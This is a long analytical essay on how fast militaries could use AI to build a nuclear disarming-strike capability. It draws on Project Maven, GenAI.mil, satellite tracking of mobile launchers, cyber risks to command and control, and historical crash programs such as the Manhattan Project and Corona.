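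If the date is met, a headquarters will have begun work about a year after the announcement, but the services might still not have trained a generation of drone specialists or learned to fight in a new way. The command is meant for large numbers of cheap drones, so it has little direct relevance to nuclear forces, except perhaps through underwater drones. It is more relevant as a sign that determined leaders can create a new organization much faster than they can change an old one. By comparison, the Army recently took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test.

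### Could a small, secret organization avoid the delays?

Most of this evidence concerns attempts to change a very large force. Steckler thinks spreading autonomous drones would require winning over hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants. A government planning a disarming strike could instead pick a few thousand people from intelligence agencies and submarine, missile and cyber units to work in secret under its top leaders, without having to change most of the military or tell it about the plan.

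Steckler's own evidence partly supports this objection. Task Force ODIN got drones and helicopters to work together on one deployment, while the Army as a whole failed to do so in the next 19 years. He also contrasts change throughout the services with the much faster adoption of AI by a central command. The operations centers that Plumb and Horowitz describe went from a new program to worldwide use in two years.

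Such an organization would avoid some barriers almost entirely, because it would not need mass training or a change in the whole force's culture. Politics would matter less, because governments already pay for spy satellites through secret budgets, though a program costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to hide this way. Approval would also be quicker, because a president could approve a list of targets with a single order, whereas a drone pilot may wait an hour for permission to fire at one vehicle.

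Keeping the program small and secret would not speed up the factories or make up for missing test data, and it might make integration worse. A small staff could plan the strike, but the weapons and sensors would still belong to several services and agencies, and many of the crews would be ordinary ones. Task Force ODIN succeeded because the people using the equipment could say what was wrong with it and get it changed. Crews who did not know what an exercise was for could not do that very well, and officials who were not cleared for the program could not point out that two of its systems used different map coordinates. A government could tell more people about the program, but the organization would then no longer be small and secret.

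Fewer people would have to trust the system, but even elite training for the crews would not settle a leader's doubts about a list of launcher positions.

How much time integration adds depends on what else the attacker is waiting for. Crews can practice in simulators and on the first few units while factories build the rest, and planners can write doctrine before the hardware arrives. If the satellites take four years to build and the training takes two, training might add no delay in a well-run program. Anyone arguing from slow adoption who added the two periods together would then be counting the same years twice. Integration is a separate delay mainly when the hardware is already in service and only the software is new, because there is no construction period for it to overlap with. The operations centers' record suggests that integration could take about two years in that case, and perhaps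 less for units that already work together every day.

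## New software in forces that already exist

Militaries seem to adopt AI fastest when it is software for equipment they already own. The main American example is Maven, a targeting system that began as a small experiment in 2017 and helped plan thousands of strikes on Iran in 2026. Its record is the strongest evidence against the argument from slow adoption.

### Maven from 2017 to the Iran war

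The Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Bateman and Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, describe five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon planned to have software pick out people and vehicles in the video.

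*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the team got the first version of its algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia by the end of 2017. The troops found the algorithms useless and disconnected them. The software later noticed a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

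After Google left the project, the data company Palantir built Maven Smart System, which puts data from many sensors on one map. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models could not handle snow or tanks, according to Bateman and Manson. The Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight. By May the corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

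Much of the later gain came from combining data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. By 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

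Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that software that recognizes objects in images raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

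Maven took about five years to become regularly useful in a war, but language models took much less time. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the military was using Claude through Maven by the start of the Iran war, 15 months later. By then the data feeds, displays and trained users were already in place.

Fielding time starts at an AI breakthrough, so it excludes groundwork that a military has already done. Maven's nine years are already over and do not count toward the delay for the next advance. A state with a system like Maven could probably use a breakthrough in image analysis within months.

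Some upgrades are still difficult. When the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products in 2026, its research chief, Emil Michael, said he could not easily activate other models because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Moving the software onto weapons has been even harder. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to help drones recognize Chinese destroyers, sometimes successfully. But Manson says the effort partly failed because the algorithms arrived late, every type of drone needed its own integration, and offices fought each other over the work.

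### GenAI.mil and the January 2026 strategy

GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models, spread much faster than Maven. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that it launched 54 days after the order to build it. Within months it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the defense workforce, and they had made 100,000 AI agents with it. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, has a commercial interest in the platform's success because he works for Google Public Sector, one of its suppliers.

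Hegseth set out the AI Acceleration Strategy in a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Sullivan cites the strategy as evidence of the military's unusual incentives. Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to troops within 30 days of their public release. He also started seven projects, each under a single leader, and gave them six months to show a first result to users. One is developing AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years."

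The memorandum treats testing, certification and security approvals as possible "blockers." A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Operational testing is required by statute, so the board cannot simply cancel it.

Hegseth's orders about data may matter more for nuclear forces. He gave military offices 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data and told the intelligence side to open its data on the same schedule. Any office that refuses a request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. An analyst searching old satellite images for missile launchers would probably gain more from these orders than from a new chatbot.

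The Pentagon can miss a deadline even when it has ordered something, as it did by a wide margin with Replicator's drones. The rule about new models seems to be working, at least for one company, because CNAS reports that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the department and the public on the same day in May 2026.

### Processing targets is not finding them

None of these figures is evidence that AI can find hidden nuclear forces. A GenAI.mil user may only be summarizing a report. During the Iran war, Maven's users used up to 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, so this measures how much people used the system, not whether it helped them. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity had produced.

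The system can process 5,000 targets a day, according to GZERO Media (2026), but the military struck far fewer. It hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the third week. One likely limit was the supply of weapons. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that after the first day commanders were saving long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. The pace picked up once damage to Iran's air defenses let aircraft drop bombs that cost less than $100,000.

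The first day's targets came from a list Central Command had kept for a long time, so AI did not have to discover 1,000 targets overnight. Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI. She has also said that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, but do not find targets. Many later targets were probably moving, which makes them more like mobile launchers. But the United States controlled much of the sky by then and did not have to hit every target at once.

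Faster processing does not correct bad data. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date.

Checking possible targets faster can greatly shorten a search for mobile launchers, but it cannot find launchers that the software missed. Suppose that satellite images of a country show 100,000 large vehicles, including 100 mobile launchers. The software recognizes 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It reports 95 real launchers and 999 false ones, so analysts have 1,094 vehicles to check. At 100 a day they need about eleven days, and by then most of the launchers will have moved. At 5,000 a day they need about five hours, but the five launchers that the software missed are still not on the list.

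The checks may also get worse as they get faster. One officer described rapidly approving Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer who did that here would send more than 90 percent of the weapons to the wrong vehicles.

Steckler objects more broadly that processing targets faster has not changed how the United States fights and did not bring it strategic success in Iran. This objection matters less for a disarming strike, which requires accurate target locations and enough weapons but no new way of fighting.

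### Better analysis of data that already exists

The fastest route to a disarming capability might be to apply better AI to data that satellites and other sensors already collect, and then use weapons already in service. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a rival might not see this kind of advance. The attacker's satellites would stay in the same orbits and its missiles in their silos, and only the software in its data centers would change.

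Maven shows how little a rival might learn about a military AI system. Its existence is public, but its budget is secret, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would tell reporters how well it performed in Iran. A foreign country can be sure that the United States uses AI to search satellite images without knowing whether the software would find 30 percent or 90 percent of the country's launchers.

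New software would have plenty of data to search. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. The Pentagon's own satellites and drones collect far more. Old images could also show which roads, tunnels and garages launcher crews prefer, narrowing the search before a crisis began.

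Other military data is in worse shape. A Navy technology officer quoted by Steckler says the Navy saves only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce. Even very good software cannot learn from sonar recordings that were not saved. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabeled.

#### How old a sighting can be

Software can also get a target's position to a weapon crew sooner. In Ukraine, the time between an American detection and a Ukrainian response sometimes fell to seconds, according to Bateman and Manson. The table shows how a shorter delay could reduce the number of warheads needed to disable the launcher from the previous section, which drives at 40 kilometers an hour during the missile's ten-minute flight. The number is the area where the launcher could be divided by the area that one warhead covers, assuming that a warhead disables any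 launcher within 3 kilometers.

| Age of the sighting when the missile leaves | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads for one launcher | Warheads for 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 140 square kilometers | 5 | 500 |
| 5 minutes | 310 square kilometers | 11 | 1,100 |
| 30 minutes | 2,200 square kilometers | 79 | 7,900 |
| 60 minutes | 6,800 square kilometers | 240 | 24,000 |

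The real numbers would be higher because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, or lower if the launchers had to stay on roads. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. With an arsenal of that size, an attack on 100 launchers is hopeless if the sightings are an hour old, but may be possible if they are five minutes old and the other targets do not need too many warheads. The best argument for taking this route seriously is that faster software could make that difference without any new missiles.

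Software cannot make a sighting more recent than the satellite's last pass. If a satellite passes once an hour, the latest sighting is on average half an hour old, and the attacker needs thousands of warheads even if it analyzes the data instantly.

The public does not know how often American spy satellites pass over a given road in China or Russia. The National Reconnaissance Office's new network made over 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 46 an hour worldwide, according to NRO (2026). Observing each of 100 launchers every five minutes would take up to 1,200 collections an hour. The real gap is probably smaller, since one collection may cover several launchers, older satellites contribute too, and the network has grown. But the United States would probably still have to use its satellites differently or launch more of them to close it.

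The newer satellites help deliver data in minutes instead of hours, but the data is less detailed, according to NRO (2025). In May 2026 the NRO said the network already supported the tracking of moving ground targets.

MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites. He found that it would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The United States now has far more than 50 spy satellites in orbit, but it does not say how many carry suitable radars. MacDonald also concluded that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system, and that states already have some of them. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that the radars in an earlier American plan could follow China's launchers continuously if their crews took fairly simple precautions. But Li did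 not think the missiles were sure to survive, because the American arsenal is so large.

Better AI would probably see through some of these tricks, but it could also invent new ones, such as planning decoys' routes to resemble real patrols. Edward Geist calls AI a possible "fog of war machine" that may help deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall in *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* that the Army's chief of staff expected electronic surveillance in Vietnam to be as revolutionary as the tank, but the Vietcong found simple ways around it.

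#### Submarines and the limits of listening

Submarines are harder to find with software alone, because existing acoustic sensors cover only part of the ocean. Software can bring out a faint trace that a sensor does pick up by combining many recordings. If the noise is random, combining *n* recordings makes a steady signal √*n* times stronger relative to the noise. Detecting a signal ten times weaker therefore takes 100 times as many recordings, and the submarine keeps moving while the sensors make them.

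Ocean noise is partly predictable, so software with a good model of waves and shipping could remove some of it and do better than this rule implies. But it could not recover a sound too weak for the sensor to register. A sudden advance in analysis is therefore a much greater danger to mobile launchers than to submarines, and a rival that depended mainly on launchers would be most at risk.

### Cyber operations against command and control

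The other route that needs little new hardware is a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command and control. Winter-Levy called this the most plausible way for AI to threaten those networks, and also the most uncertain. An attacker might disable early warning systems or block launch orders, and the flaws it would exploit may already exist. The attacker might also steal information about where the rival's submarines are. It would then not need to detect their faint sounds, but a submarine on patrol rarely transmits, and even its own navy may know only roughly where it is.

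AI has become much better at breaking into networks since Winter-Levy's interview in March 2026. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the newest OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The simulation had no active defenders, and a company's network is a poor stand-in for a nuclear one. Still, an attacker could use such a new skill almost immediately, because it would not have to build satellites or missiles first.

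Nuclear powers protect against such an attack by running separate networks that use different frequencies and different software, and some of the equipment may not be digital. To stop a launch order, the attacker has to cut every path the order could take. If there are five paths and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting each one, its chance of cutting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

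That calculation holds only if the paths fail independently. If several of them rely on the same chip or the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and an AI that is very good at finding flaws might find it. Analog equipment helps because it has no software to attack.

An attacker would also probably need lasting access, since it cannot know when a crisis will come. If the defenders had a 5 percent chance of discovering the intrusion each month, the chance that it would stay undetected for two years would be 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. Discovery could be very dangerous for the attacker, because the defenders might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

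AI could weaken this protection if it let an attacker break in a few hours before the strike. That would be difficult on a network with no outside connection, because the attacker would usually have to plant code in advance through a supplier or an insider. The attacker also couldn't test the code on the real network without risking discovery. Defenders will use AI to find and repair their own flaws, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A military that waives security approvals to adopt AI sooner may also make its networks easier to attack.

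Even if the attacker cut every connection, it could not cancel orders the rival had already given. A British submarine commander who lost all contact with London might open the prime minister's letter of instructions. If Russia still operates something like the Soviet-era Perimeter system, cutting off its leaders could trigger the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

A cyberattack would be most useful combined with better image analysis. If it delayed the rival's launch orders by an hour, the attacker could strike each launcher soon after a satellite found it, and would not need fresh sightings of all 100 launchers at the same moment. But the first explosions would warn the remaining crews to scatter, or to fire if they had the authority, and the submarines at sea would be as hard to find as before.

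## What wartime urgency speeds up

Major American weapons programs take about 11 years on average to reach their first trained units, but the United States built the atomic bomb in less than four. A government that believed its survival depended on a disarming capability would move faster than the peacetime schedule. It could waive paperwork, spend freely and take risks, though it would still need factories, materials and trained people.

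### Four crash programs

Four American programs illustrate how fast a government in a hurry can move. The Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs. The proximity fuze was a small radio device that set off an anti-aircraft shell near its target. Polaris was the first nuclear missile that American submarines could fire from underwater. Corona, the first successful spy satellite, dropped capsules of film that aircraft caught in midair.

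| Program | Start | First working system | Useful numbers in service | Years to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | October 1941 | Test explosion, July 1945 | About 50 bombs, mid-1948 | 3.8 and 6.7 |
| Proximity fuze | August 1940 | Hits on target drones at sea, August 1942 | Nearly 2 million fuzes, end of 1943 | 2.0 and 3.4 |
| Polaris | December 1956 | Underwater launch, July 1960 | Nine submarines, end of 1962 | 3.6 and 6.0 |
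| Corona | February 1958 | First film returned, August 1960 | Enough film to recount Soviet missiles, September 1961 | 2.5 and 3.6 |

How many bombs count as a useful number is partly a matter of judgment. Two atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, but a disarming strike would have needed dozens. Production also slowed after Japan surrendered, so a program that stayed urgent would have reached 50 bombs sooner.

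Waiting for approval was the easiest delay to remove. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, obtained the highest priority for materials within days. When the project ran short of copper for its magnets, it borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile program, was sped up in peacetime. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Navy moved the planned date for the first submarine from 1963 to 1960.

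The Manhattan Project used its money mostly to pursue several approaches at once. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would succeed, so the project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. Suppose each of the four had an even chance of working within three years, independently of the others. Trying all four at once would give a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one would work within three years, whereas trying them one at a time could take twelve.

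Leaders also accepted risks that a peacetime program would have avoided. The Navy ordered the proximity fuze into production when only about half of the test rounds worked. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of the design, because the designers trusted it and had enough uranium for only one bomb. For Polaris, the Navy accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500, and shipbuilders inserted a missile section into the hull of an attack submarine they had already started building.

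Production was harder to speed up than design. The designers of the uranium bomb had essentially finished by February 1945, but the plants in Tennessee did not supply enough uranium until July, so a better design would not have produced a bomb any earlier.

Urgency did not prevent flight failures either. The first Polaris test missiles failed in 1958, and a fully successful flight came only in April 1959. Corona's first 13 launches returned no film, because rockets failed, cameras jammed and capsules went missing. But the program had enough rockets to try again about every six weeks, so it got through those failures in 18 months. At one launch a year, that would have taken more than a decade.

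Some faults remained after the rush. Polaris submarines had been on patrol for years when engineers concluded, by the mid-1960s, that as many as three-quarters of the warheads in one version of the missile might not have exploded, largely because of a defective safety device. A hidden fault like this could cause a disarming strike to fail.

Training caused less delay for the Polaris submarines because the Navy overlapped it with construction and gave each submarine two crews. Secrecy delayed the proximity fuze longer than training did. Ships used the fuze in combat from January 1943, but the Army's field artillery had to wait until December 1944 because commanders feared that the Germans would recover an unexploded shell and copy the fuze.

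These four projects are also famous because they succeeded. The Air Force began developing a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946, and had spent about $1 billion without a nuclear-powered flight when President Kennedy canceled the project in 1961. The B-29 bomber was used in the war, but Steckler notes that the military rushed it into production before testing was complete and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

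So a determined government might get a first working system in two to four years, and useful numbers of them in roughly three and a half to seven, if the science is ready and the project succeeds. This is much faster than the peacetime average, but a disarming capability would need several such projects to succeed together. The government would also have to combine the resulting systems into one force, which the designers of the proximity fuze never had to do.

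### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is the best current example of a country adapting to survive. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said it was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People had doubted his original promise of one million. In October, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers 2026) reported that the defense ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That figure covers only deliveries to the agency, not national production.

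Designs change quickly too. Brave1, the government-backed accelerator behind Test in Ukraine, moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, according to Ruzic. Programmers work close to the units and update their software under fire. Charities raise money for a particular unit's needs within days. Ruzic thinks other countries could copy some of these methods but could not reproduce the conditions behind them without a comparable war.

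Russia adapts at least as fast as Ukraine. For *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, Laichter (2026) visited an institute where Ukrainian researchers take captured weapons apart. They estimated that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. By the time a countermeasure is ready, Russia may have made one to three more changes. In October 2026 the researchers were examining a small magnetic sensor that might keep a drone on course when jamming blocks its satellite navigation. They did not yet know whether Russia could install it in large numbers.

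Russia's jet-powered drones are a recent example of a full cycle. Ukraine's fastest interceptor drones typically flew at 300 to 400 kilometers an hour, too slow to catch the jet drones. At the start of October, ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reported that better prototypes had scored hits, but that building enough of them and training pilots could take up to six months. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped between 50 and 60 percent of the jet drones during the summer, 66 percent in October and 77.4 percent in the last full week of November, when 255 of the 1,126 that Russia launched got through. These figures come from the Ukrainian military, and the rate varies from one attack to the next.

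Larger weapons have taken longer. Muchitsch reports that Ukraine designed the Bars, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, in 2024 and had it in mass production by April 2026. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts output of long-range drones at about 300 a day, or some 110,000 a year, roughly 1 percent of the total Zelensky gave.

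Even in wartime, Ukraine was slow to replace foreign parts. Nearly all its drones used Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38 percent still did by 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. After almost five years of fighting for its survival, Ukraine still depends on its allies for the interceptors that stop ballistic missiles, and it is running low on them. A country attempting a disarming strike would need far more interceptors, and better ones, for its own missile shield.

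#### Why satellites and submarines change more slowly

A small workshop can alter a cheap drone by hand and get feedback from its pilots within days. The large number of drones also makes it easy to learn what works. Suppose a change raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 50 to 60 percent. Engineers would need about 390 flights of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, by Steckler's figure, so a test using a tenth of them would take about a day. A navy with twelve missile submarines has too few to run such a comparison on the boats themselves.

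Engineers can send new software to a satellite in orbit, but they cannot give it a larger antenna. The Space Development Agency plans for each of its satellites to last five years, long enough for a drone maker that revises its design every three months to go through 20 versions. Software on the ground that searches satellite images can change as fast as any drone, so in a crash program the analysis would probably improve well before the sensors did.

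Ukraine also learns quickly because the enemy fights back every night. If an interceptor is too slow, its crew finds out within minutes. A state preparing a disarming strike can hold more exercises, but they don't provide this feedback from combat.

### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The Pentagon has tried to get some of this speed without a war for survival. Its AI strategy, as quoted by Sullivan, calls for a "wartime approach to blockers." An earlier attempt, the Replicator Initiative, promised thousands of systems but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Most of those delivered were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

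Drone Dominance, a program that began in 2025, has done better. It holds competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the drones and the Pentagon orders from the companies with the best scores. In March 2026, the 11 winners of the first Gauntlet received orders for 22,320 small attack drones, with half due within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The Pentagon accepted the first batch in June (Edwards 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By August 25, more than five months after the competition, the companies had delivered 13,440 drones, and only three of the 11 had finished (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

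Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of the non-Chinese motors, batteries, chips and sensors that US rules require. Officials knew about the shortage and hoped large orders would persuade companies to build new parts factories. That may work, but the factories must be built before the orders can be filled.

The designs improved faster than the deliveries. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometers. In the second, about six months later, all 11 tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the new winners and wants more than 200,000 by 2027.

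Delivering 13,440 drones in five months is a big improvement on Replicator, so a simpler competition and a budget evidently helped. But Ukraine makes about that many drones in half a day, if Zelensky's figure is right.

The war with Iran sped up some deliveries, though it did not threaten the survival of the United States. *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a Pentagon announcement that American forces in the Middle East had received more than 25,000 systems during the year. More than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones, which the troops urgently needed. Just over 100 were unmanned boats and underwater craft, the systems most similar to the drones that would have to follow a rival's submarines.

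### What a total war would change

Steckler concludes that a total war against an equal power such as China would reduce most of the barriers to military AI, but not all of them. He expects political objections to disappear first and approvals to speed up soon afterward. The United States set up its War Production Board, with broad power over industry, within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Military culture would take a little longer to change. Ukraine's senior commanders were skeptical at first of small piloted drones, and later of drones guided by fiber-optic cable, until soldiers at the front showed how badly they needed them.

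Wartime urgency would also shorten testing, although Steckler doubts that commanders would accept equipment that put their own troops at too much risk. He thinks they would choose large numbers of simple weapons over advanced ones that might not work. That would help an army that needed attack drones, but it would help much less with a disarming strike, because sensors that can find submarines have no simple substitute.

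Wartime urgency would do the least to speed up industry and the solving of the hardest technical problems. A government at war can pay any price for a component, but if no factory outside China makes it, somebody has to build such a factory. Integration would also remain difficult.

War might also start these changes too late. Steckler points out that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. In Iraq, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents. Troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds died because supplying them was delayed by several years. Steckler thinks that what the military had built and practiced with beforehand would matter far more than anything it could improvise.

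His warning fits a short war best. A disarming capability would not have to be ready on the first day, and a conventional war between nuclear powers could last for years, as the war in Ukraine has. The Manhattan Project produced its first bombs only in the last month of World War II. But Japan had no nuclear weapons, whereas a nuclear power that saw its enemy getting close to a disarming capability could threaten to use its own weapons, or use them, before the work was finished.

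### A rival on alert

Open war lets the attacker's government waive its rules, but it has a further drawback for the attacker, since it gives the rival reason to protect its nuclear weapons.

Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations an attacker already knows, and most of their missile submarines are in port. On high alert, the launchers leave their garrisons, more submarines go to sea and bomber crews stand ready to take off.

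The difference between peacetime and a crisis can be very large. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers based at ten garrisons, and ten missile submarines. In peacetime, ten launchers are on the roads and two submarines are at sea. In a crisis, the rival sends out 80 launchers and seven submarines. Assume that destroying a garrison takes two warheads, that destroying a launcher on the road takes 11 (the earlier estimate for a sighting five minutes old), and that the attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding and following each submarine. These numbers are illustrative.

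| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads for the garrisons | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for launchers on the road | 110 | 880 |
| Total for the launchers | 130 | 900 |
| Chance of following every submarine at sea | 64 percent (0.8²) | 21 percent (0.8⁷) |

Leaders in a crisis are more likely to launch before the first warheads land, because they are awake, near their command posts and readier to believe a warning. If wartime urgency led an attacker to adopt AI two years sooner, the attacker could still lose most of the benefit if it then needed seven times as many warheads.

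However, an announced alert may involve much less than this. Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces to a high state of alert in February 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Novinky's *Ruské námořní jaderné síly jsou v plné bojové pohotovosti, prohlásil Patrušev* (2026). In July 2026 his aide Nikolai Patrushev told RIA Novosti that the naval nuclear forces were fully ready for combat. Neither announcement shows that more launchers left their garrisons or more submarines went to sea.

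Alerts are also hard to sustain. Submarines need maintenance, trucks wear out and crews have to rest, so a rival that sends seven of its ten submarines to sea in the first week cannot keep them there for three years. The attacker's crash program would probably take at least that long, and by the time its weapons are ready, the rival may have returned to something close to its normal routine.

A long conventional war could wear down nuclear forces directly. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. Sinking them would have left fewer at sea, but it risked provoking the nuclear attack that the Navy hoped to prevent.

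### Secret urgency in peacetime

The most dangerous case for a rival is a program that its enemy treats as urgent but keeps secret, because the rival then has no reason to raise its alert. Corona, a crash program in peacetime, is a partial precedent. The US government called the satellites Discoverer and told the public they were for research.

Less than four years after Corona began, photographs from a few of its film capsules had also made a disarming strike look more feasible with bombers the United States already had. By September 1961 they had helped persuade American intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers, far fewer than many officials had feared. That month, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on this small force, using bombers that would fly low through gaps in Soviet radar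 coverage. Kennedy never ordered the attack, and even a mostly successful one might have left millions of Americans dead.

Larger programs are harder to hide. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and concealed its purpose from nearly all of them, but Soviet spies were among those who knew. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The US government could hide the project's budget in its enormous wartime spending, which a government at peace could not do.

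Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise its weapons, for example by passing off a constellation that could drop nuclear warheads from orbit as a data center in space. Such a constellation would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and one well-placed spy could expose it. A government working in secret would also give up some advantages of a wartime program. It could still approve projects quickly, fund several approaches at once and skip tests, but it could not order car factories to make satellite parts, and it would have difficulty explaining to Congress why it wanted thousands of interceptors.

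An urgent secret program is therefore much better suited to improving software, adding a moderate number of satellites and modifying existing missiles than to building a missile shield or a large fleet of underwater drones. A government might feel such urgency in peacetime if it had a lead in AI that it expected to lose within two or three years. Its program would build hardware more slowly than a wartime one, but it might also need less hardware, because most of the rival's launchers would still be in their garrisons.

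## AI that does the defense engineering

The crash programs of the 1940s and 1950s depended on human engineers to design parts, check drawings and diagnose failures. Govind Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of this work, along with systems integration, compliance paperwork and much of production planning, and so make military hardware about ten times cheaper. In a longer report, he estimates that a country could field a disarming capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. His is the strongest challenge to the argument from slow adoption, because he accepts that a state has to build real hardware and claims only that AI would make the work much faster.

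He imagines AI coworkers that run around the clock, work much faster than people and share everything they know with one another. Humans would keep the tasks that AI still did badly, such as running experiments. His scenario does not require superintelligence or better robots.

### The case for tenfold cheaper hardware

Pimpale takes his main evidence from the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that launch satellites. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, most of it engineers' pay and analysis. Finance, legal work, compliance and other administration make up another 21 to 22 percent, nearly all of it desk work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the products, which includes materials and welders but also quality engineers.

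These shares suggest that AI would cut costs by much less than a factor of ten unless it also removed most of the production cost. The table treats all R&D and administration as free with AI, which is generous because the R&D budgets also pay for propellant and test facilities.

| What AI makes free | Company with the larger R&D share | Company with the smaller R&D share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D and administration | 3.2 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |
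| The same, plus half of production costs | 6.5 times cheaper | 3.9 times cheaper |
| The same, plus four-fifths of production costs | 16 times cheaper | 9.8 times cheaper |

Pimpale expects large savings in production too, because companies buy many of their parts, and the price of a part includes its supplier's engineering. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to measure which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, while its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost a few thousand. Most of the difference covers development and qualification testing, and the maker has to recover that cost from a small number of sales.

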